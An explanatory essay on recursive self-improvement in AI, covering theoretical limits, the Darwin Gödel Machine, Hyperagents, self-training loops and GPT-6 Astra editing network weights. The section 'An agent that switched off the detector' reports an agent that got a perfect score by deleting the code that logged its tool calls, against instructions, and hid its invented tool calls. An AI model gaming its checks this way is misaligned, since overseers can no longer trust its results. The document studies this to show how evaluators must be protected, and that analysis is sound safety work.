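Undecidability is different because a program can't overcome it by rewriting itself. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly, and the best-known example is determining whether a given program will ever stop. A program and all its future versions together amount to one program, because anyone could run the original, follow each rewrite and read off the final answer. If some later version could decide every case, the original would already have been a way of deciding them. Information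 from outside could settle particular cases, but answers to every case would have to come from a source that no program could imitate.

The busy beaver problem shows how a missing axiom differs from undecidability. The problem is to find the largest output that a simple computing machine of a given size can produce before it stops. No program can do this for every size, but *Busy beavers gone wild* (2009) proves that for each size, some extension in Turing's style settles which upper bounds are true. So an axiom can fill each gap, though no general method finds all the right axioms.

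As far as anyone knows, people can't solve undecidable problems in general either, so a machine could be subject to all these limits and still far surpass every human. How much it can improve depends mostly on algorithms and time.

### Yampolskiy's case against self-improving software

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper collects arguments that recursive self-improvement may be impossible. He claims only that its possibility "remains unproven". His main arguments assume different things and belong to different kinds of limit:

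| Argument | What it assumes | What self-modification can do |
|---|---|---|
| Physics limits the speed and memory of any computer | Known physics | Move towards the limit, which is still far off |
| Some problems take too long even with the best algorithm | Unproved conjectures about computation | Push the limit back |
| Some problems have no general solution | Nothing beyond standard proofs | Nothing |
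| No test can pick out the intelligent programs from all possible programs | A system that must judge arbitrary programs | Avoid it by judging only some programs |
| A system can't confirm its own soundness | Proof within the same system | Avoid it by accepting weaker evidence |
| Later versions gain very little information | No input from outside | Avoid it by learning from the world |

The argument about testing for intelligence relies on Rice's theorem, which states that a property is undecidable if it depends only on what programs compute and if some programs have it and others don't. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a particular purpose avoid this problem. He then raises a more practical one. A change may make a system better at chess and worse at poker, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as an improvement.

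The argument about information comes from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. If a program produces its own successors without outside input, the first program and the number n are enough to reconstruct the nth version, and n takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. The millionth version therefore contains at most about 20 bits more information than the first, apart from a fixed overhead. The mathematics is sound, but information here means the length of a program's shortest description, which can be very different from its usefulness. The rules of chess already determine perfect play, so a perfect player contains hardly any more information in this sense than a list of the rules. Yet no one has come close to writing such a player, because the computation would take too long.

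Yampolskiy also offers a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, then changes itself and solves it. The change was part of its way of solving the problem, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument would show that nobody can learn anything by studying alone. It confuses being able to solve a problem now with being able to become a program that can. The toy machine was always able to become one that could add up to 900 in a second, but it could not do this until after its rewrite, so the improvement was real.

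Yampolskiy makes a stronger case when he argues that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp. In one version, a system needs all its memory just to hold a model of itself. Schmidhuber's design avoids that problem because a program can include a short routine that prints the whole program, and so can hold a complete description of its own code. The system may still not understand that code, though Yampolskiy does not prove that it can't. He also worries that small errors may build up unnoticed from version to version, which is a practical risk whose seriousness depends on how good the tests are.

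### Von Neumann's threshold and its 2026 descendant

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked why machines generally make things simpler than themselves, while living things have descendants at least as complex as they are. He conjectured that "there exists a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", meaning that each machine builds a simpler one. Machines above that size, if arranged in the right way, could each build more capable ones.

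His evidence was a design for a machine that reproduces itself. It has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes without interpreting them, and a controller. The tape describes all three. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape and the constructor build a new machine from it, then attaches the duplicate to the new machine. If a random error changes the description of an extra part, later generations inherit the change, and natural selection can begin.

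The design proves that a machine can build its equal, but not that every simpler machine must build something worse or that machines above the threshold will improve. Von Neumann admitted that he had no adequate name for the quality he meant, which he described as "the potentiality to do things". Without a definition of it, nobody can calculate the critical size.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a version for AI. They conjecture that a program can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own code, evaluate the result and modify the code accordingly. They call this the introspection threshold. The proofs in their appendix establish less than the conjecture.

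One theorem is that a program above the threshold can reach any other program through a finite series of changes. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a routine that tries all possible strings in order, much as someone could reach any novel by typing every possible sequence of letters. Reaching a particular program a thousand bits long could take around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and most of the programs along the way would be no better than the first.

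Another theorem is that a program able to make any chosen edit to any part of itself must have the threshold's structure, a working body plus a complete description of it. The theorem assumes that the program receives none of its own code from outside and computes every change itself. The first assumption excludes the ordinary case of an AI agent opening a file that contains its own source code. Zhang and colleagues regard such an agent as still dependent on outside support. But if the system includes the computer that stores the file, or the whole laboratory, that support is no longer outside. Steady improvement also may not require the power to edit everything, since a system could keep getting better for a long time while some of its code stays fixed.

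They also use Rice's theorem to show that no evaluator can correctly judge every possible successor. So they simulate each candidate for a limited number of steps, which gives a definite answer but can miss a fault that appears later. If the evaluator accepts only changes with a Schmidhuber-style proof, their program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine, and its rewrites are optimal in the same limited sense.

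The most practically useful result concerns safety. If a program can rewrite all of its code, it can also rewrite any safety rule in that code, including the part that checks the rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only a barrier outside the program's reach can guarantee that the rule survives. Lenat had reached much the same conclusion by experiment when he protected a small layer of Eurisko from its own heuristics.

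They judge that today's language models have not been shown to cross the threshold, partly because no one has established that a model can access its own weights, which are far too large for it to read as text. They also review studies with conflicting results on models' self-knowledge. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained for the task, but another compared 21 models and found no such advantage. The threshold is still a conjecture, so a model's failure to meet it would not show that the model, or a larger system built around it, must stop improving.

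## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold that lets the model read, write and run code. The scaffold is itself code, so the agent can edit it like any other program. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold. It evaluates each rewrite with a coding test, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof. The "Darwin" in the name refers to the system's archive, which keeps agents from many lines of descent.

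### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with one simple agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. The agent has two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view a whole file or overwrite it. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
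3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts fifty more, and the best agents go on to a longer test.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent is random but favours agents that score well and have few working children. An agent's weight in the draw is

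1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, only about twice the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth of the tasks. So the system often returns to weaker agents it has barely explored.

Early on, one agent replaced its command for overwriting whole files with a command that swaps a single exact piece of text and makes no edit if that text appears more than once. Many later agents descended from this agent. Another agent added a check on its own answers. If its solution was empty or changed only the test files, it started again, up to a total of three attempts.

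The system can't change the model's weights, the benchmark, the rules for choosing parent agents and keeping their children, or the instructions given to o1. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training script to produce a new model, but they leave this for later work because training is expensive.

### The scores and what they are worth

The main test was a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a filtered set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. The best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked solved 51.0 per cent of the same tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

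On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the 50 tasks, or came from selecting agents that had scored well on them by luck.

Most of the improvement seems to be real, because it partly carries over to another benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which neither it nor its ancestors had attempted. The results of changing the model are more mixed. On SWE-bench, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0 per cent in the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent in the evolved one. But on Polyglot, where the search had used a different model, the evolved scaffold raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6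 to 36.8 per cent. This gain of about one point is weak evidence that the improvements carry over between models, though Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite it as further support.

OpenAI has since abandoned SWE-bench Verified. It said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, after an audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it examined reject correct solutions. These faults make the 50 per cent score hard to interpret as a level of skill, but they matter less for the rise from 20 per cent, since the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same kind of task.

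### How much of the gain was recursive?

Better and better agents are not enough to show recursion, because a fixed program could also have produced them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for recursion. What the system keeps from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the part that makes the revisions must then use what it gained to help produce its own next improvement.

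Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran three reduced versions of their system, which help to separate these effects:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version of the system, the first agent made every change, so the scaffolds improved without any improvement in the agent revising them. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, while the full system gained 30. The 11-point difference is the best evidence that better agents were also better at revising themselves. In addition, 51.3 per cent of the full system's child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in the other version.

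The comparison is not quite even, because the full run cost about twice as much as either of the last two versions in the table. They all ran for the same number of rounds, but nobody knows what the cheaper versions would have scored with $22,000. On Polyglot, a ten-point gap is only five tasks. But three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

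The archive mattered more than self-revision. Without it, one bad change made every later agent worse, and the score hardly changed. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

The design also assumes that an agent that solves more coding tasks is better at rewriting itself. This is plausible, since rewriting itself is a coding task, but an agent may improve at one without improving at the other. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to measure the second skill more directly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, not just by the agent's own score. Another, Live-SWE-Agent, skips the long search and changes its tools while working on a task.

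### An agent that switched off the detector

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its own behaviour. When a log grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and test results instead of using the tool. To catch this, the scaffold added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in Claude's own text, Claude had copied the format without running anything. Agents could score up to 2 points, and full marks also required them to use tools every time they called the model.

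One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, by improving the records of tool use and deleting imaginary calls from the text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, so the detector found nothing even though Claude could still invent tool calls.

This is the same kind of failure as Eurisko's heuristic that put its name on other rules' discoveries, but Lenat's remedy of a protected layer would only partly have fixed it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they found that cheating was more common when the functions were visible. But the scoring relied on a log, and the agents could edit the code that wrote it, so protecting an evaluator from tampering also requires protecting everything it reads.

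In the main experiments, the researchers inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of cheating. Cheating was possible because o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests when it diagnosed a failure and could have passed on the answers.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could change how an agent carried out an improvement but not how the system decided what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removed this restriction. Its system is a single editable program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left, and it may change anything in the program. The system keeps the archive, and the main experiments also keep the frozen model, the tests and a fixed rule for choosing parents.

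On Polyglot the new system did about as well as the old one. The difference appeared in tasks other than coding, where being good at the task no longer helps an agent to rewrite code. One was to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. Another was to write the reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores below are medians over five runs on tasks that the agents had not seen:

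| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The score of 0.0 on paper decisions understates the underlying model's ability to judge papers. The first agent didn't give its answers in the required format, so every answer counted as wrong. Some of the rise to 0.710 came from learning the format. Still, a fixed meta agent usually failed to learn even the format in 100 rounds.

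The difference between hyperagents and the version people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant on either task. So the editable meta agent mainly saved the researchers from adapting the system to each new subject. This result is useful for the claim about tools because that step had depended on people.

### Testing the improver by itself

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. They had hyperagents developed on the paper-decision and robot-reward tasks produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. The agents' grades had to match those of human experts.

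Their measure, imp@50, is the test score of the best task agent that a meta agent produces in 50 rounds, minus the score of the task agent it started with. A value of 0.5 would mean that the share of test solutions graded correctly was 50 percentage points higher for the best new agent than for the starting one. The meta agent may not change itself during these rounds, so imp@50 measures its skill at the start.

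The original meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0, as did the Darwin Gödel Machine's method when it used its own original agent. Agents from the hand-adapted version did little better when moved to mathematics. The transferred hyperagents made large gains, nearly all of which came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent. The meta agents had developed methods that are useful in any subject, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had raised the score.

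This is much more direct evidence of recursive improvement than a rising benchmark score, because it measures the reviser separately from its products. It closely fits the first of Luo and colleagues' two links but doesn't test the second, because the meta agent was frozen. In a separate experiment, hyperagents kept modifying themselves in a new setting, and the results suggest that gains can build on earlier ones.

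However, the starting task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so imp@50 includes the easy step of fixing the format along with any real skill at grading. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also chose which hyperagents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved, so these were not typical products of a run. The researchers don't claim to have shown improvement that accelerates or has no limit.

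### When a loop levels off

A model with frozen weights presumably has some limit, however good its scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) sets out when a loop of this kind must slow down. Its result is called the stationarity dichotomy, where "stationary" refers to the set of changes the agent can reach.

Suppose that the quality of the agent's work can never exceed some ceiling B, and that each round raises it by some amount. All the gains together can't exceed the distance from the starting quality to B:

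gain₁ + gain₂ + gain₃ + … ≤ B − starting quality

If quality starts at 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.60, the total gain is at most 0.40, so no more than 40 rounds can each add 0.01 or more. The gains must shrink towards zero. If every round instead adds at least some fixed amount, however small, quality eventually passes any ceiling. This is possible only if the set of reachable changes keeps growing.

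Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that their mathematics is elementary. They assume that a new scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes while the weights stay the same. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation, which would let it check repairs it previously couldn't. They also assume that each set of weights has a final ceiling that no scaffold can pass. A frozen model would then level off eventually, but its gains could first stay steady or even rise for long stretches. They conclude that safety rules requiring a new assessment only after further training would miss these gains.

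Both assumptions are open to question. An agent with frozen weights could write a program that trains a second model and then use that model as a tool. Whether this breaks the ceiling or counts as a change of weights depends on whether the second model is considered part of the system. The Evaluation Problem applies here too, since any loop's score levels off at the maximum of a fixed benchmark, even if its abilities are still growing.

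Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that agents revising their own work on SWE-bench tasks gained less with each round. They also found that in 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code fell steadily from one commit, or saved change, to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools show the same decline, so it may be a normal part of programming. The researchers have no direct evidence that a growing scaffold delays the levelling. They describe an experiment that would help, keeping the model fixed and adding abilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they didn't run it.

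The reduced versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine come fairly close to this experiment. With the same frozen model, gains tapered off quickly when the first agent made every change, but continued for longer when the agent making the changes could itself improve. This is consistent with better scaffolds making new changes possible, but the search may just have been more efficient.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) includes a log of 13 rounds of changes to the scaffold of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Its score on 48 tasks rose from 0.156 to 0.204, 0.221 and 0.225 in the first three rounds, and the next two rounds produced no changes worth keeping. A later version reached 0.305, well above the ceiling of just over 0.22 that the first five rounds suggested. When the researchers removed components to see which ones mattered, three of the four important ones were new tools from round 6 onwards.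 Scores can therefore level off and then rise again when a useful tool is added. The same version fell to 0.269 when the researchers doubled the amount of text the model could take in at once. Small improvements are hard to trust because that drop is larger than the gains of rounds 2 and 3 combined.

Adding more agents doesn't raise the ceiling much either. If a system picks the best answer from several agents, it can do no better than the best agent's ceiling, though it may get there sooner. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks. But when Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tried 30 agents built on two Claude models, most failed on the same 23 of 55 tasks. Agents from different companies might have more varied weaknesses, but the researchers didn't test this.

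### A loop that trains a model

The next step is to let the loop run the training that changes a model's weights. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes a system that does this for post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model at particular tasks. The system trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights for an NVIDIA competition in which models solve puzzles by working out a hidden rule.

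In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same model and training code. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data. Another agent then read a summary of the results and rewrote the search policy for the next round, including a list of ideas not to try again. It could not change its own basic instructions, which the researchers called a constitution.

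The final model scored 0.86 on the competition's public leaderboard and ranked 8th of about 4,000, while the best human entry scored 0.87. The system had used the same leaderboard between rounds to decide what to try next, so the score is not a fully independent test.

Shi and colleagues put more weight on a change of strategy. In later rounds, the system's agents raised the overall score on its internal test to 0.93 or 0.94. The internal score on equations, the weakest type of puzzle, rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. But the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system then stopped trying to raise the internal score and began requesting changes that might lower it while raising the leaderboard score.

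They describe this as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That is partly right, but people had already written into the constitution that the leaderboard took priority and that a gap between the two scores was a warning sign. The agents noticed that the warning applied and worked out what to do about it.

The trained model also never took over the work of the agents that trained it. Each round started again from the original model and kept only the policy and the record of findings from earlier rounds. The researchers chose this design because errors had accumulated in an earlier one, where specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work. The process was modestly recursive because it improved its own search strategy, but the better Nemotron model didn't improve the next round. The researchers later ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion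 weights, where they had no human results for comparison.

### The "last AI built by humans"

In September 2026, researchers in China posted a preprint on what it would take to build "the last AI built by humans", a system that could create its own successors. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes the preprint's five-level scale. Humans lead development at the lower levels. Further up, systems increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide how to fix them, and eventually they also improve the methods they use to improve themselves.

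By that description, the Darwin Gödel Machine belongs around the middle, because it finds and fixes weaknesses but can't change the step that diagnoses them. A-Evolve-Training is probably close to it, since it revises its search policy within a fixed constitution. Hyperagents come nearer the top because they can edit the procedure that proposes improvements, though people still choose the tasks and the tests. The scale ranks systems by what they can take over from people, not by how much they improve, so Eurisko, which wrote rules for writing rules in the early 1980s, would also rank quite high even though it stalled.

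Live Science describes A-Evolve-Training as a limited example of recursive self-improvement with modest gains. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubted that such experiments lead any further and called the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense". He pointed out that programs that refine themselves from feedback have existed for decades, and that doing the research needed for a more powerful successor is much harder. He said a system must also be able to improve its own training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

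This objection is too strict as a definition, because the transferred hyperagents were better improvers than the original despite having no control over training or hardware. It is much more convincing as a prediction about how far such systems can go. Every system here relied on people for its starting model and its measure of success, and any of these fixed parts could become the limit. A-Evolve-Training weakens one part of the objection by showing that agents can run post-training on a fairly large model for weeks without help.

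The preprint raises some of the same doubts. It says that self-improving systems might need enormous computing power and human supervision to check that each gain is real, and it acknowledges that the effort would be pointless if developing and testing each new model cost more than it was worth. Someone would also need a reliable way to tell a more capable system from one that had learned to exploit its tests. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, questioned whether anyone could ever identify the last model built by humans, because the paper describes machines taking over responsibility gradually.

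Bentley's demand for real-world testing would slow the loop considerably. A coding agent can run thousands of tests in parallel and restore its files after a mistake. A robot practising grasping needs real time for each attempt, may need a person to reset the scene, and wears out its gripper. Luo and colleagues reviewed the research on robots that learn from their own experience and found improvements in behaviour, in later learning and in the learning procedures, but none of the physical studies had yet isolated a gain from recursion.

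## A language model that edits another network's weights

The agents in A-Evolve-Training changed a model's weights by running ordinary training. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more direct method. The four researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of much smaller networks and asked it to work out what the networks did, to repair them, or to write new ones. Astra could not run a training loop, so it had to choose the weights by reasoning about what each part of a network computes. The researchers call this weight-space programming, and they predict that language models will soon optimise neural networks this way.

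### Why weights are hard to read

Each weight is a number, such as −0.180 or 0.191, that sets how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Training repeatedly measures the network's errors and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce them, so nobody picks the numbers individually. Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher at Anthropic, said in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that language models are "almost grown", so even the people who train one don't know how it does what it does. Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025), in *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields*, note that researchers have traditionally seen weights as opaque by-products of training.

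Individual neurons also tend not to have obvious meanings. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that researchers first looked for one neuron per concept and
didn't find it. In 2023 they had some success with combinations of neurons, where neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat" and neurons 1 and 3 "chair". But on real language models, different teams got different maps of the same network.

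That picture may be too pessimistic. Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, recently estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in one mid-sized model have a single main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this result important but thinks people got too excited about it.

Researchers usually find out what a neuron does by running the network. Ameisen compares this to studying a mouse by seeing which parts light up, switching one off and watching what changes. Working from the weights alone is harder. *LLM은 신경망 가중치를 읽고 쓸 수 있을까요?* (2026), a Korean translation of the MIT post's introduction, includes the researchers' view that almost nobody could predict a network's behaviour from its raw weights, or write a Go-playing network by hand.

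### Reading, repairing and writing networks

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorts the MIT researchers' eight experiments into strong and weak evidence. He first credits the researchers for publishing every prompt, reply and piece of code, which makes the results unusually easy to check.

Most of the reading experiments are in his weak group. In one of them, Astra read the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network without tools and answered, with 99 per cent confidence, that the game was Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. It named the right game for all four networks it was given. But the Breakout network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and the weights for the agent lay along the bottom row of the grid, where a paddle would be. Astra also named the shapes that three image generators had learned to draw. The weights in a generator's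 last layer already look rather like the picture, which made this task easier than it sounds.

Two other reading tests were harder. Astra correctly identified the training language of three small language models in all six attempts, after the researchers had removed the models' first and last layers. Its stated confidence was 0.48 to 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a random guess among the three candidates. In the same models, Astra also listed the copying heads, components that repeat earlier text, and its list exactly matched the heads found by measurement. This is the best of the reading results because it could be checked against a definite answer.

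Astra failed all four times to tell from the weights alone which model was sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear. Once it could see which parts of a text the models attended to, it got all three pairs right, but guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

The evidence for repair is stronger. One network, trained by trial and error with a standard method called PPO, drove a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp. It failed in all 256 attempts. Astra, working without tools, changed 3.5 per cent of the network's weights in a single edit, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Maier considers the measurement solid but points out that it covers one task and one edit.

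Astra also wrote networks from scratch for three simplified Atari games, in one reply each and without seeing a game played. The researchers compared them with networks that they had trained with PPO:

| Game | Score of Astra's network | Score of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

Astra used Python to help write a network of 1.5 million weights that plays Go on a small 9×9 board. The network won 26 to 43 per cent of games against a PPO network of the same size when Astra couldn't test its work, and 70 to 79 per cent when Astra could run the network 50 times while writing it. The researchers didn't try it against an established Go program.

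Maier's main reservation about these networks is how Astra made them. For Breakout, it devised a rule (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then translated the rule into weights. This takes skill, but it doesn't require understanding trained weights. The method also works only where Astra can state a good rule, and nobody can state one for general reasoning. Maier would have liked a comparison with the same rule written as an ordinary program.

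### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

The most discussed experiment concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 800 million weights. It writes out its reasoning before it answers and often gets stuck repeating the same few lines, a fault its documentation mentions. In an early test, 85 of 96 answers reached the length limit of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the Chinese news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* from IT之家.

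The researchers asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics. They gave it a Python session containing the weights and let it run the model up to 50 times on batches of practice problems or on its own texts. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs what it did from the published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair reasoned productively, and the other was a looping version of the same reasoning.
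2. It ran all eight through the model and recorded the model's internal state at each token. The state is a list of 1,024 numbers to which every layer adds something.
3. It averaged the states for the looping texts and subtracted the average for the productive ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction *u*, the way the state moves when the model loops.
4. It traced much of this movement to layers 15 and 19. Each has a block of weights with 3,584 columns, and each column is a list of 1,024 numbers that the layer adds to the state, in larger or smaller amounts depending on the text.
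5. It changed the columns so that they no longer pushed the state along *u*.

The change to each column follows a simple formula, where *a* is the amount by which the column points along *u*:

new column = old column − α × a × u

With α = 1, the push towards looping disappears. With α = 6 it reverses, so a column that used to push the state 0.2 towards looping pushes it 1.0 away. Astra tried several versions on fresh batches of practice problems:

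| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Practice problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction in place of *u* | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The random direction hardly helped, so the benefit came from the particular direction Astra had found. Astra kept the last version, which changes only the columns that contributed most to looping. It changes 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers, a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

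On the final tests, the share of answers cut off at the length limit fell sharply and the scores rose. MATH-500 and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers cut off | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The edit is tiny, but finding it took a lot of work. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the attempt lasted 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting during a service outage, and involved 80 runs of Python code. Luck may also have played a part, since Astra made only one attempt at each budget. With a budget of 25 runs of the model instead of 50, it raised the MATH-500 score to only 14.1 per cent.

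### An obstacle removed

Qwen could probably already solve many of these problems before the edit. It finished only about 7 per cent of its MATH-500 answers, and about 8 per cent counted as correct, so it was nearly always right when it finished (the grading must have accepted a few unfinished answers). After the edit it finished about 67 per cent, and roughly seven in ten of those were right. It was now completing problems, presumably including harder ones, where it had previously got stuck in a loop. Astra had practised only on mathematics, but the IFEval score rose too, which fits this explanation because loops spoil every kind of answer.

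Takehi and colleagues tested the explanation on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model from Google that rarely loops. Astra could raise Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. They conclude that editing removed an obstacle to an ability Qwen already had, but couldn't give Gemma an ability it lacked.

One failure on one very small model doesn't show that edits can never add an ability. The repaired car performed a manoeuvre it had never completed before, and the Breakout network began with no abilities. But in both cases the missing behaviour was easy to describe. Better mathematical reasoning is hard to describe, which may be why training is still the normal way to produce it.

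The evidence for the repair is good. A Hugging Face engineer rebuilt the edited model from the logs and reran the evaluation, and the software project behind TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* has published recordings of both models answering the same questions. Barry ran his own tests and got similar scores. He also asked whether the search needed a language model at all.

Barry noticed that Astra had spent about eight hours choosing which columns to change and by how much, after finding the loop direction in 15 minutes. The choice can be written as a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which a computer finds the best values that satisfy a list of simple inequalities. Here it looks for the smallest change that pushes looping text away from *u* and leaves productive text almost alone. His program took about a minute per solution:

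| Version | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from a repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

The last version finds the loop direction without a language model, using a simple program that spots repeated text. It did almost as well as Astra while changing an eighth as many weights. However, Barry took the choice of two layers and the general form of the edit from Astra. His result shows that ordinary software can do the slow part of the job, but not that it would have diagnosed the fault.

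### Could people have done it?

Takehi and colleagues describe Astra's skill as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". The comparison with humans is only their expectation, since none of the eight experiments, as Maier describes them, includes a person attempting the same task.

Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a good human researcher could do all of this. He wrote three lines of Python that turn the first layer of a game network into a heatmap showing which squares of the grid matter most. He thinks most of the games are easy to recognise from these heatmaps. To fix Qwen's loops, he would have compared looping texts with normal ones and weakened the weights responsible. This is a known technique and almost exactly what Astra did. People have also written the weights of small language models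 by hand.

Maier raises a similar doubt about the copying heads, because Astra found them with a method that human researchers had published. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do these things only because it had learned from people's earlier experiments.

These arguments are persuasive that the ideas were mostly human, but weaker about reading the network. Goedecke used a computer to draw his heatmap, while Astra read the game network without one, which he accepts is superhuman mental arithmetic. One reader also disputed that the heatmaps are obvious, and Goedecke already knew the answers when he judged them obvious. Giving the published networks to researchers who don't know the networks' function would easily settle the point.

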